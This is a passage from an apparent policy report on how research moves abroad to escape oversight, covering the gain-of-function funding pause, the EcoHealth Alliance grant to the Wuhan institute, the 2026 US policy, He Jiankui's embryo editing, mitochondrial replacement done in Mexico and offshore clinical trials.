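To measure a shift, researchers would have to compare papers on influenza, SARS and MERS from before and after October 2014, by country and by funder, with papers on viruses that the pause didn't affect. Dias and colleagues made a similar comparison for the select agent rules. *Pathogen Security* reports their finding that anthrax researchers produced 17 papers per million dollars of funding before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to 6. For an unregulated bacterium used as a comparison, it fell proportionally less, from 26 to 17. The study measured the cost of research, not its location, and the rules may explain only part of the difference, but the same kind of comparison would help show whether research had moved.

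The field is also small enough to trace one laboratory at a time. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern, a handful of them in the United States. Someone could check who funded each experiment in their papers from 2014 to 2017, although this would miss unpublished work.

Without such a study, people can read the pause in two ways. It may have substantially slowed the riskiest work. NIH was the main funder of this research in the United States and had also paid for the Rotterdam experiments, so its withdrawal mattered a great deal in so small a field. Kawaoka's group spent part of the pause using a system without live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and planned to propose tests on the virus itself once the pause ended. The pause also disrupted safer research.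 At the advisory board's 2016 meeting, an analyst from Gryphon Scientific said many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause covered them. The pause suspended all of Pekosz's laboratory work on seasonal flu, though he says he was not proposing to create a new virus.

The pause had little legal reach beyond US funding. But the total amount of dangerous research would have stayed the same only if laboratories with other funding had taken up the work NIH stopped, and there is no good evidence that they did. The only documented case of other funding keeping this work going is Fouchier's restart in February 2013, about 20 months before the funding pause began.

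## Attaching conditions to research money spent abroad

The 2014 pause stopped experiments in Rotterdam because NIH was paying for them. NIH money also reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but through an intermediary, and the agency had much less control there. A foreign laboratory agrees by contract to follow a funder's rules in exchange for money, so the funder needs no legal authority in the laboratory's country. But the funder does need someone to pass the rules on, check that the laboratory follows them and report back.

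### From the grant to the foreign laboratory

When an American recipient passes NIH money to a foreign partner, a condition reaches that partner in four steps.

1. NIH writes the condition into the notice of award, the document that sets the terms of a grant. Federal grant regulations are part of the same terms, and NIH can add special conditions when a project looks risky or a recipient has a poor record.
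2. The recipient, such as a university or nonprofit, signs a subaward agreement with the foreign institution. The recipient must assess how likely the institution is to break the rules, and must make sure that it can see the institution's records.
3. The foreign institution does the work and sends its results to the recipient, which supervises it through reports, calls and visits.
4. The recipient describes the work to NIH in an annual progress report, or sooner if a special condition requires it. NIH can then ask questions, add conditions, or suspend or end the grant.

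NIH has no direct relationship with the foreign institution under this arrangement. It learns about the work mostly from the recipient, which chose the partner and usually wants the project to continue.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to study bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit working on diseases that spread from wildlife to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan institute. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) audited this grant and two later ones. The three grants totaled about $8 million, of which EcoHealth passed $1.8 million to eight partners.

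On May 28, 2016, after reading EcoHealth's second annual report, officials at NIH's infectious disease institute wrote that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth planned to make chimeric coronaviruses, which combine genetic material from different viruses. It replied on June 8 that the work was meant to explain how MERS might have originated in bats and was highly unlikely to produce anything dangerous. It also offered to stop all experiments with any new virus that grew faster than a set benchmark, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, and to tell NIH and help decide what to do next.

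On July 7 the officials decided that the pause did not apply. As a condition of the grant, they required EcoHealth to stop work on any chimeric virus that exceeded the growth benchmarks and send NIH the data. In 2018, after the P3CO framework had replaced the pause, they reviewed the grant again and decided that it did not need the framework's higher-level review either. The terms for the fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded that of the natural strain by more than one log (tenfold).

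A condition like this is a reasonable way to handle an experiment whose outcome nobody can confidently predict. The funder allows the work to start and reconsiders if something unexpected happens. But the funder has to hear about the result promptly, and in this case the funder did not.

The fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019. NIH's parent department requires officials to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that NIH asked for this one before July 2021. EcoHealth submitted it on August 3, 2021, nearly two years late. NIH then concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold benchmark. By that time the grant had been suspended for more than a year, so NIH had no funded work left to stop.

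EcoHealth disputes much of this. It says that it uploaded the report in July 2019, that NIH's system locked it out because the grant had just been renewed, and that NIH did not return its calls. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had started the report online and contacted NIH about it that month, but found no evidence that it had mentioned technical trouble. EcoHealth also says that NIH misread the experiment, and that it had already described it in its fourth-year report, submitted on time in 2018. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth was supposed to notify it.

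In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind both reports, which might have settled the question. EcoHealth had a contractual right to see the institute's records and passed on the request, but the institute did not supply them. EcoHealth points out that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the institute 18 months earlier. This objection seems fair, because a funder's best leverage over a foreign partner is the ability to withhold the next payment, and NIH had already given that up.

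Until then the institute had cooperated. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, EcoHealth staff met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. The auditors blame the later breakdown partly on political pressures that a grant agreement can do little to counter. They also criticise the federal regulations for relying on the grant recipient to monitor its partners.

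### Whether the work should have been paused

The auditors took no position on whether NIH was right to place the work outside the pause and the P3CO framework, or on whether NIH or EcoHealth had interpreted the growth data correctly.

Some scientists think NIH got the first decision wrong. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, has argued that the Wuhan experiments met the definition in the pause and that NIH should not have continued to fund them. The disagreement is largely about what officials could "reasonably" have anticipated, since that was the pause's test. The stop-and-report condition gives the critics some support, because officials would hardly have written it if they had thought faster growth impossible. But faster growth could have been possible without being likely enough to anticipate, and the fifth-year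 results do not establish what NIH should have expected in 2016.

The procedure was weak whichever side is right, because the agency that funded the work also decided whether anyone outside the agency would review it. Under P3CO, the infectious disease institute told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer a project to the institute's own review committee. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH check whether staff followed this instruction.

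### Closer supervision and heavier penalties

NIH accepted most of the auditors' recommendations outright and said it generally agreed with the one on foreign partners. It had already imposed tougher terms on EcoHealth in August 2022, including inspections of partners' facilities every six months and progress reports twice a year. In May 2025 it went further and announced that it would stop issuing grants with foreign subawards until it had a new structure, in which the foreign institution receives its own award, linked to the main grant. That gives NIH a direct relationship with the foreign laboratory, though the laboratory can still refuse to hand over its notebooks.

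In 2023 HHS also barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. A funding penalty works best on an institution that expects to need the funder again, so the shorter ban was probably the heavier punishment. EcoHealth depended mainly on government grants and contracts and private donations, while the Wuhan institute had already lost its American money.

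### The policy of July 2026

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025, told agencies to cut off "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. In June, NIH ended support for existing projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. It refused to consider exceptions, which officials had allowed during the 2014 pause. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them involving tuberculosis.

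The U.S. government issued the new policy on July 20, 2026. It sorts research by what an experiment might produce, where it takes place, and with whom.

| Research | Federal money |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, anywhere | Banned |
| Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Available only after a national review body advises that the project does not meet the definition |
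| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or done outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | Banned |
| Research that could threaten health, the economy or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Available only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |

A project must meet both parts of the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The first is a list of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, letting it infect new hosts, or recreating an extinct one. The second is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital admissions that health services could not handle. Plenty of ordinary microbiology meets the first part, so whether a project is covered often depends on how reviewers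 interpret the second.

The ban on research in countries of concern is much broader, because it covers all the life sciences, including studies of heart disease as well as bird flu. The policy generally permits purely computational biology unless an entity of concern is involved, and it gave officials 120 days to list these entities. Huxiu reports that the ban covers researchers in China. If so, no agency could now fund a project like EcoHealth's work in Wuhan, even if every experiment were harmless.

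The ban keeps American money out of laboratories that the government does not trust, but the government also loses the reports, visits and access to records that came with the money. Supporters of the ban can point out that the conditions on the EcoHealth grant failed when NIH most needed them, but NIH learned what it did about the fifth-year experiment only because the grant required a report. China has a large research budget of its own, so for institutions like the one in Wuhan, the ban probably affects who pays for the work more than whether it happens.

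Elsewhere, agencies must decide whether oversight is adequate, and the policy is not quite clear about whose oversight counts. Its definition refers to a country with inadequate oversight, but its instructions tell agencies to assess whether the institution doing the research meets American standards for biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). An excellent laboratory in a poorly regulated country could fail under the first wording and pass under the second. The head of the funding agency decides, consulting the Secretary of State where appropriate, and uses a "risk-based method" that the policy leaves the agency to work out.

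### Private money and penalties

The policy covers private money only through the yearly disclosures that federally funded institutions must make. Agencies pass these on to the White House and may treat the details as confidential business information. The U.S. government acknowledges that a ban would need new statutes.

GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would go further by denying federal research grants to any institution that conducts certain gain-of-function experiments. The bill would not regulate private research directly, but a university that accepted private money for one such project would risk all its federal research grants.

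The penalties in the July policy are also severe for institutions that depend on federal money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may hold an employer responsible for a violation by one of its researchers. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who obtain its money by deception.

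The policy also sets a firmer deadline than the EcoHealth grant did. A researcher whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours, which removes the argument over what "immediately" means. The rule still depends on the researcher recognising that the work may have become dangerous, and on an institution abroad telling its American partner.

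### Objections and unfinished guidance

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports strong oversight but argues that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would make it harder for the United States to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, was more positive about the international part, and sees the policy as a step towards holding the rest of the world to high American standards (CIDRAP News, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). At home, he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit the research.

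Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The tuberculosis projects show why the wording matters. Huxiu notes that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the policy is meant to prevent. Scientists who can't tell whether their work qualifies have a reason to look for money elsewhere, so a vague rule may drive away safe projects along with risky ones.

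Much depends on the guidance that agencies write for institutions, which the July policy requires by November 17, 2026. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up local review bodies and name an official to handle these cases. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. The suspension is due to end once the guidance and the national review body are both in place, and agencies can then process the projects under the new rules.

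A separate biosafety policy that NIH proposed in August would require a senior official at each institution to promise in writing that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve that assurance every four years.

### What other countries require

An agency that has to judge foreign oversight will find that rules differ widely between countries. These differences matter most for countries with BSL-4 laboratories, which can handle the deadliest pathogens. Global BioLabs, an academic project that maps these facilities, counted 69 of them in 27 countries in 2023, including some under construction or planned. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), which draws on a more recent version of the map, found BSL-4 laboratories operating in 19 countries and Taiwan, with four more countries planning or building them.

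GAO then compared the published rules and guidelines of ten G20 members with American ones. It divided the American guidance into ten components, such as risk assessment, staff training and keeping an inventory of pathogens, and checked whether each member had something comparable.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
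| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Countries were more likely to have rules against accidents than against misuse. Nine of the ten members had at least somewhat comparable guidance on biosafety programmes, but only seven had it on biosecurity programmes. GAO found no provision in the general biosecurity guidance of Australia, China or the European Union for overseeing dual-use research, which is work whose results someone could use to cause harm.

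GAO also compared rules for the most dangerous pathogens and experiments, for which American rules add precautions to nine of the ten components. Canada had comparable language for seven of the nine, and Australia and China for six each. Some countries may keep such rules secret, so the true figures could be higher.

These scores measure how closely a country's documents resemble American ones, and GAO did not rate any country's standards as strong or weak. GAO based the first comparison on a federal safety manual that is only advisory in the United States. Japan scored zero because GAO excluded the general rules it found there as too narrow, since they apply only to genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials said that research institutes generally take those rules into account for other organisms too, and some Japanese universities publish their own safety manuals.

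GAO also did not test whether anyone enforces the rules. An agency that relied on documents alone might conclude that China's oversight was adequate and Japan's was not, which is probably not the result the July policy was meant to produce. To find out what a laboratory does, an agency would have to inspect it or examine its records, which requires the cooperation of the laboratory and often of the host government.

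## Embryo editing: concealment in China and the search for permissive countries

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. In this case, the most notorious one of embryo editing, the paperwork looked complete because somebody had forged it, and a check of the records might well have exposed the forgery. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) notes that some people call the case ethics dumping, which means taking research that reviewers at home would judge unethical to a poorer or less regulated country. The label fits badly, because He Jiankui worked in his own city and Chinese rules already forbade the experiment. Most of the people who have crossed borders to avoid review of such work, or talked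 about doing so, are American.

### How He Jiankui avoided review

The experiment used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV depend on to infect cells. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports provincial investigators' findings that He Jiankui started the project in June 2016, raised the money himself and organised a team with some overseas members. From March 2017 the team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. One couple dropped out and five did not conceive. The other two couples had three children, the twins and a baby born later.

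The team recruited the couples with a forged ethics approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so other people took the blood tests in the volunteers' place. The doctors who transferred the embryos did not know they had been edited, according to the court's account in Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site. Because the funding was private, no public funder had a reason to examine the plan.

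Accounts conflict over whether the experiment received ethics approval. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) printed excerpts from He Jiankui's then-unpublished manuscript describing the experiment. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, the manuscript states that the study received approval in March 2017 from the ethics committee of a Shenzhen hospital, Harmonicare Women's and Children's. The hospital denies reviewing the study and says the signatures were forged. The court also found that the documents were forged. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* nevertheless blames both the hospital and the university for failing to review and supervise the work effectively. That criticism has some merit even if the certificate was fake, because neither institution stopped the work during the 20 months in which the team recruited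 and treated couples.

The experiment broke at least four sets of Chinese rules, on embryonic stem cells (2003), assisted reproduction (2003), ethics review (2016) and the safety of biotechnology research (2017). Researchers could keep an edited embryo alive in the laboratory for at most 14 days and could not implant it. But these were ministry rules and guidance documents, with weak legal force and no adequate penalties. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, recounts that in 2015, shortly before the project began, the government also stopped requiring approval for the clinical use of high-risk technologies such as gene therapy. The requirement had never covered clinical research. Hospital ethics committees were therefore probably the main safeguard, and a forged certificate was enough to get past them.

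Prosecutors resorted to a general crime, illegal medical practice, which covers people who treat patients without a doctor's licence. The charge would have been much harder to bring against a licensed fertility doctor who edited embryos in the same way. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Two colleagues from medical institutions in Guangdong received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty. The court concluded that they had acted for fame and profit. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports the court's finding that He Jiankui had turned to fertility treatment after learning that embryo editing could make money.

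The court heard the case in private to protect the families, so outsiders can't examine the evidence of forgery or judge whether anyone more senior knew. The finding that a small team had deceived everyone else was also convenient for the institutions that had failed to supervise it. No account places the experiment outside China, so this was concealment rather than relocation. The project might have ended in 2017 if a clinic had checked the certificate with the hospital's ethics committee.

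### What foreign scientists knew

He Jiankui earned his doctorate at Rice University in Houston, then worked at Stanford, and kept in touch with American scientists. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018, seven months before the public did, according to correspondence that the Associated Press obtained. Mello replied that he did not want to be kept informed. Stanford reviewed its researchers' contacts with He Jiankui and found that they had not participated in the embryo editing, according to its *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He*.

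Michael Deem, the Rice bioengineer who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, had closer ties to the project. Deem told the Associated Press that he had been in China when volunteers gave their consent. His lawyers later said that he had done no human research on the project. Rice opened an investigation in November 2018, and Deem has since left the university.

Rules tied to an institution have the advantage that they can cover its employees' work abroad. Rice could investigate work in Shenzhen because it employed Deem, but it began only after the births had become public. People who had only heard about the pregnancy had no clear duty to report it, and it was not obvious whom they should tell. They had no confidential channel for reporting such work to the Chinese authorities or to an international body.

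### What China changed

China circulated two draft regulations on biotechnology in 2019, and *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes them as a response to the scandal. The most important change was to the Criminal Law, which since March 2021 has made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the most serious. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the offender lacked a medical licence. China also revised its Civil Code to restrict such work.

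Ethics review changed more gradually. Measures issued in 2023 set review requirements for universities and research institutes as well as hospitals, and added a second review by outside experts for certain high-risk work, including basic research that edits human embryos. In July 2024 the science ministry's ethical guidelines on genome editing ruled out clinical research on heritable editing for now. Chinese guidelines can be more than advisory. *What counts as an embryo?* notes that scholars regard the same ministry's 2025 guidelines on lab-grown organ models as binding norms.

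These changes should make a repeat less likely. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the prison sentences "definitely a deterrent" in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. But a recent case suggests that hospital review is still unreliable. In March 2025 a child in Shanghai died within days of an experimental gene-editing treatment whose edits would not have been inherited. Qiu (2026), in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, writes that the hospital approved the treatment before it had toxicology results showing liver and kidney damage in monkeys. The family paid the research team $860,000 to develop the treatment, and the consent form did not warn that the child could die.

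The researchers then published their preclinical results without mentioning the death. Chinese authorities have since dismissed two researchers and disciplined several others, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). This time a hospital had approved the treatment, so checking only for forged certificates would not have caught the problem.

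### A New York team in Mexico

The clearest case of moving to avoid review involved a related technique, mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. To avoid passing on a mutation in that DNA, a doctor moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor egg whose own nucleus has been removed, then fertilises it with the father's sperm. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

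The first baby conceived this way was born in 2016. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York had treated a Jordanian couple who risked passing on Leigh syndrome, a severe and often fatal neurological disease. Zhang said that "to save lives is the ethical thing to do." Fortune (2016) reported that his team went to Mexico because the United States did not authorise the procedure.

The team created the embryo in New York and moved only the last step, the transfer to the mother's womb, to Mexico. This gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, a way to respond. The FDA had refused Zhang's request to run a trial, and he had promised not to use the technique again without permission, but he kept advertising it to older women who wanted to conceive. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution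 has a long way to go* recounts that the agency objected both to creating such embryos and to exporting them. Zhang, who still had a clinic in New York and so had a good deal to lose, took down his international company's website and said he would comply.

The FDA has no such power over foreign clinics that do the whole procedure themselves. A Nature report republished in July 2026 by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group critical of embryo editing, found a small number of clinics worldwide offering mitochondrial replacement as an infertility treatment, a use that no rigorous trial has shown to work. In November, a STAT investigation described it as routine in the reproductive tourism industry in countries without regulation. Most of the people who travel for it are patients, and a rule aimed at American scientists would not stop them.

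### The FDA rider and the American startups

A company that wants to test a new treatment on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to the annual spending law to keep the agency from considering any trial involving edited embryos. The FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge such an application, and the law treats the application as never received, so the trial can't lawfully start. Congress has to renew the rider every year.

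The rider does not restrict laboratory work. A separate provision denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but a company can edit embryos with private money as long as nobody starts a pregnancy. The United States therefore permits the research needed to develop a product but blocks the first trial, so the chance of refusal at home in the inequality for moving research is 100%.

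Embryo editing is also easy to move to another country. Many countries have fertility clinics, and parents can travel for the treatment and go home. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate by Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, that the editing itself could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A regulator can refuse to let a company sell a drug that it tested improperly abroad, but no country will refuse entry to a baby because it was edited as an embryo abroad.

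Researchers looking for a country without a clear ban on heritable genome editing also have options. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues summarise, found none that allowed it, but only 70 had clear policies against it. Up to 26 therefore had no clear prohibition, and countries outside the survey may also lack one.

Preventive, the San Francisco company that Harrington co-founded, is the best funded of the startups. It announced about $30 million in October 2025, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that the company had been searching for places that allow embryo editing,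 with the United Arab Emirates as one possibility, and that executives had privately spoken of an interested couple with a genetic disease. Preventive says that it does only preclinical work, which is compatible with looking for somewhere to hold a later trial.

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian startup that has since closed, considered working in Honduras. *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025) describes Próspera, a privately run zone there that advertises "flexible" regulation and hosts companies testing gene therapies against ageing. Biopolitical Times' *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* took the company to be planning pregnancies with edited embryos in 2026 or 2027. But the Bloomberg report it relied on, republished by the Jewish World Review, said the timetable might have applied to the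 company's earlier idea of editing adults, and Undark describes the Próspera plan as one for adult trials.

Manhattan Genomics instead campaigned to revise the rider. Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli launched the company in August 2025 under the name Manhattan Project, and planned to start with mice and move on to primates and human cells before trying embryos. In NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*, Tie said she hoped to persuade regulators with evidence. The company closed in March 2026 over what Tie called "co-founder conflict". She then started Origin Genomics, which promised to "operate exclusively in the United States". *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the new company was testing its repair technique on cells in New York.

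None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, at home or abroad. The rider has made founders think about other countries, but no relocation has been documented yet, which may be because the technique isn't ready. Founders who think it soon will be have far more reason to leave than those who think it needs many more years. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimate that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

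### Laws that follow researchers abroad

A government worried about relocation could apply its prohibition to its own nationals everywhere. China already does this in part, because its Criminal Law generally covers crimes that Chinese citizens commit abroad, although prosecutors may decline to pursue a case if the maximum sentence is three years or less. A Chinese scientist who implanted an edited embryo in another country could therefore face trial at home, particularly if the court saw the case as one of the most serious. The ethics measures and the 2024 guidelines mainly govern institutions and projects in China, so they would do little about a Chinese scientist who took a job at a foreign clinic.

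After his release, He Jiankui said he would open a laboratory in the United States, but in 2025 Biopolitical Times reported that he could not leave China because the government had seized his passport. Seizing a passport is a simple way to stop one notorious scientist, but a government could hardly do it to every scientist who knows how to edit an embryo.

A law with an uncertain reach can also obstruct research that is legal where it takes place, as happened in Germany. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 let scientists import embryonic stem cells only if the cell line existed before January 1, 2002, so that German demand would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. Violators faced up to three years in prison. German criminal law can also apply to people who help from Germany with something done abroad, even if it is legal there, and to some acts of public employees abroad. Scientists at German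 universities therefore feared prosecution for joining foreign projects that used newer cell lines.

In 2008 the German parliament moved the cut-off date to May 1, 2007 and limited the act to cells located in Germany. The change freed scientists to collaborate, but it also let German researchers work abroad with cells that the act barred from laboratories in Germany. Parliament could have kept the wider reach and specified which foreign work was a crime, but it would then have been punishing Germans for research that their British or Swedish colleagues could do openly.

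Heritable genome editing would be an easier subject for such a law because many countries already oppose it. But proving the offence would usually require records and witnesses from the country where it took place, and that country's government may not want to help. A law based on nationality would also not cover a company that paid local doctors to do the procedure, unless it applied to anyone who funds or organises the work from the home country.

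Licences can restrict some of this work without a new law. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses base editing and prime editing, newer methods that change DNA without cutting through both strands. It told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Nonprofit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research, and a clinic willing to break patent law might not care. But a company that relies on these methods and hopes to attract investors and eventually sell its treatment openly would find it hard to ignore the prohibition.

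### A moratorium or a regulated route at home

In May 2025 the three gene and cell therapy societies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members include many of the scientists and companies that edit the cells of sick patients, so the call does not stem from general hostility to the technology. The technical argument for waiting is strong. CRISPR sometimes changes the wrong part of the genome or deletes large stretches of it, and it can edit only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may miss serious errors in the rest and transfer the embryo.

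Newer tools have reduced some of these problems. In 2026 researchers reported using base editing to correct disease-related variants in human embryos with relatively high efficiency. But their paper says clinical use "remains premature", according to an account republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

The medical need is also small. Most couples at risk can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an unaffected embryo, so editing would mainly help the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease. One analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. A 2020 report by the American and British science academies estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass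 on sickle cell disease. Berry argues that because so few patients need embryo editing, it makes sense only for enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter, which is what many supporters of a moratorium fear.

Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the rider has "held a line" and bought time for a decision that should not be left to individual customers. He expects some parents to use enhancement reluctantly, because others are using it. If one country permitted enhancement, families in countries that had refused to might feel the same pressure.

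Supporters of a regulated route want careful research in their own country to answer the safety questions before anyone starts a pregnancy. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Preventive, welcomes private money because the NIH does not usually support embryo research. She would start with couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy, genetically related child. She also thinks some founders are naive about how hard it is to do embryo editing properly. Hysolli argues that if the tools prove safe, it would be unethical not to use them.

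Britain has tried this approach with mitochondrial replacement, which it legalised in 2015. Doctors there have treated 22 women, and eight children had been born by July 2025. Taipei Times (2025) reported that all eight were healthy at birth and developing normally, with no or low levels of the harmful mutations in their blood. Andy Greenfield, a reproductive medicine specialist at Oxford who was not involved, credited decades of lawmaking, public consultation and medical follow-up as well as the science. A clinic that treats travelling patients in an unregulated country has little reason to monitor the children for years, and its failures may never become public.

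Eight young children are too few to establish long-term safety, and mitochondrial replacement does not carry the same risk as embryo editing of cutting DNA in the wrong place. The British programme also did not stop clinics elsewhere from selling the technique for infertility, because it was meant for families at risk of serious mitochondrial disease. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that the American barriers harm infertile patients and cites recent studies in which the technique helped women have healthy children. If she is right, a wider legal route might allow some of these patients to be treated at home, but if the technique does not work for infertility, that route would only put an ineffective treatment under American supervision.

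The same problem would limit a regulated route for embryo editing. If the FDA could approve trials for severe genetic disease, a company like Origin Genomics would have a good reason to stay, but someone who wanted to produce more intelligent children would still have to go elsewhere. Congress could still drop the rider without approving any trials. The FDA could then review an application and ask for more animal data, and even if it refused the application, the applicant would learn what evidence might change the decision.

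## Clinical trials moved to countries with weaker review

Relocation for embryo editing has so far mostly been discussed rather than done, whereas drug companies have run trials in other countries for decades, usually openly. Most of these trials take place in countries with capable regulators, but a few have taken place where review was weak, forged or missing.

### Why sponsors run trials abroad

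The sponsor of a trial is the company, agency or charity that organises it and usually pays for it. A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug has an effect in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in a much larger group. Testing uses up patent life, so a company will pay a lot to save time.

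Finding patients is often slow. DCRI (2025), a presentation from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, cites an analysis of cardiovascular trials in which sites enrolled a median of 8 patients in North America and 16 in Eastern Europe, while South American sites enrolled about 25 each. Trials also cost less in many countries, and some governments require local trials before they approve a drug.

Sponsors may also want patients who have never been treated, because earlier drugs could confound the results. Such patients are easier to find where few people can afford care. *Global Inequalities in Clinical Trials Participation* (Lou, Díaz-Faes and colleagues, 2026) notes that joining a trial is sometimes the only way to get treatment in poorer countries. That access benefits patients but makes their consent less free.

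Lighter review can also attract trials. Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The requirement comes from a law on interstate commerce, so a trial held entirely abroad does not need an IND. The company can still use the results to seek American approval if the trial met good clinical practice. The sales lost by leaving, one term in the inequality for moving research, may therefore be close to zero.

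### How much testing takes place abroad

The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 based on key trials with about 26,000 participants. About 34% of the participants were in the United States and 66% were abroad, according to figures in FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* (2026), weighted by the size of each drug's trials. More than half of the U.S. participants were in trials of seven drugs that companies tested only in the United States. For the other 39 drugs, about 18% of participants were in the United States.

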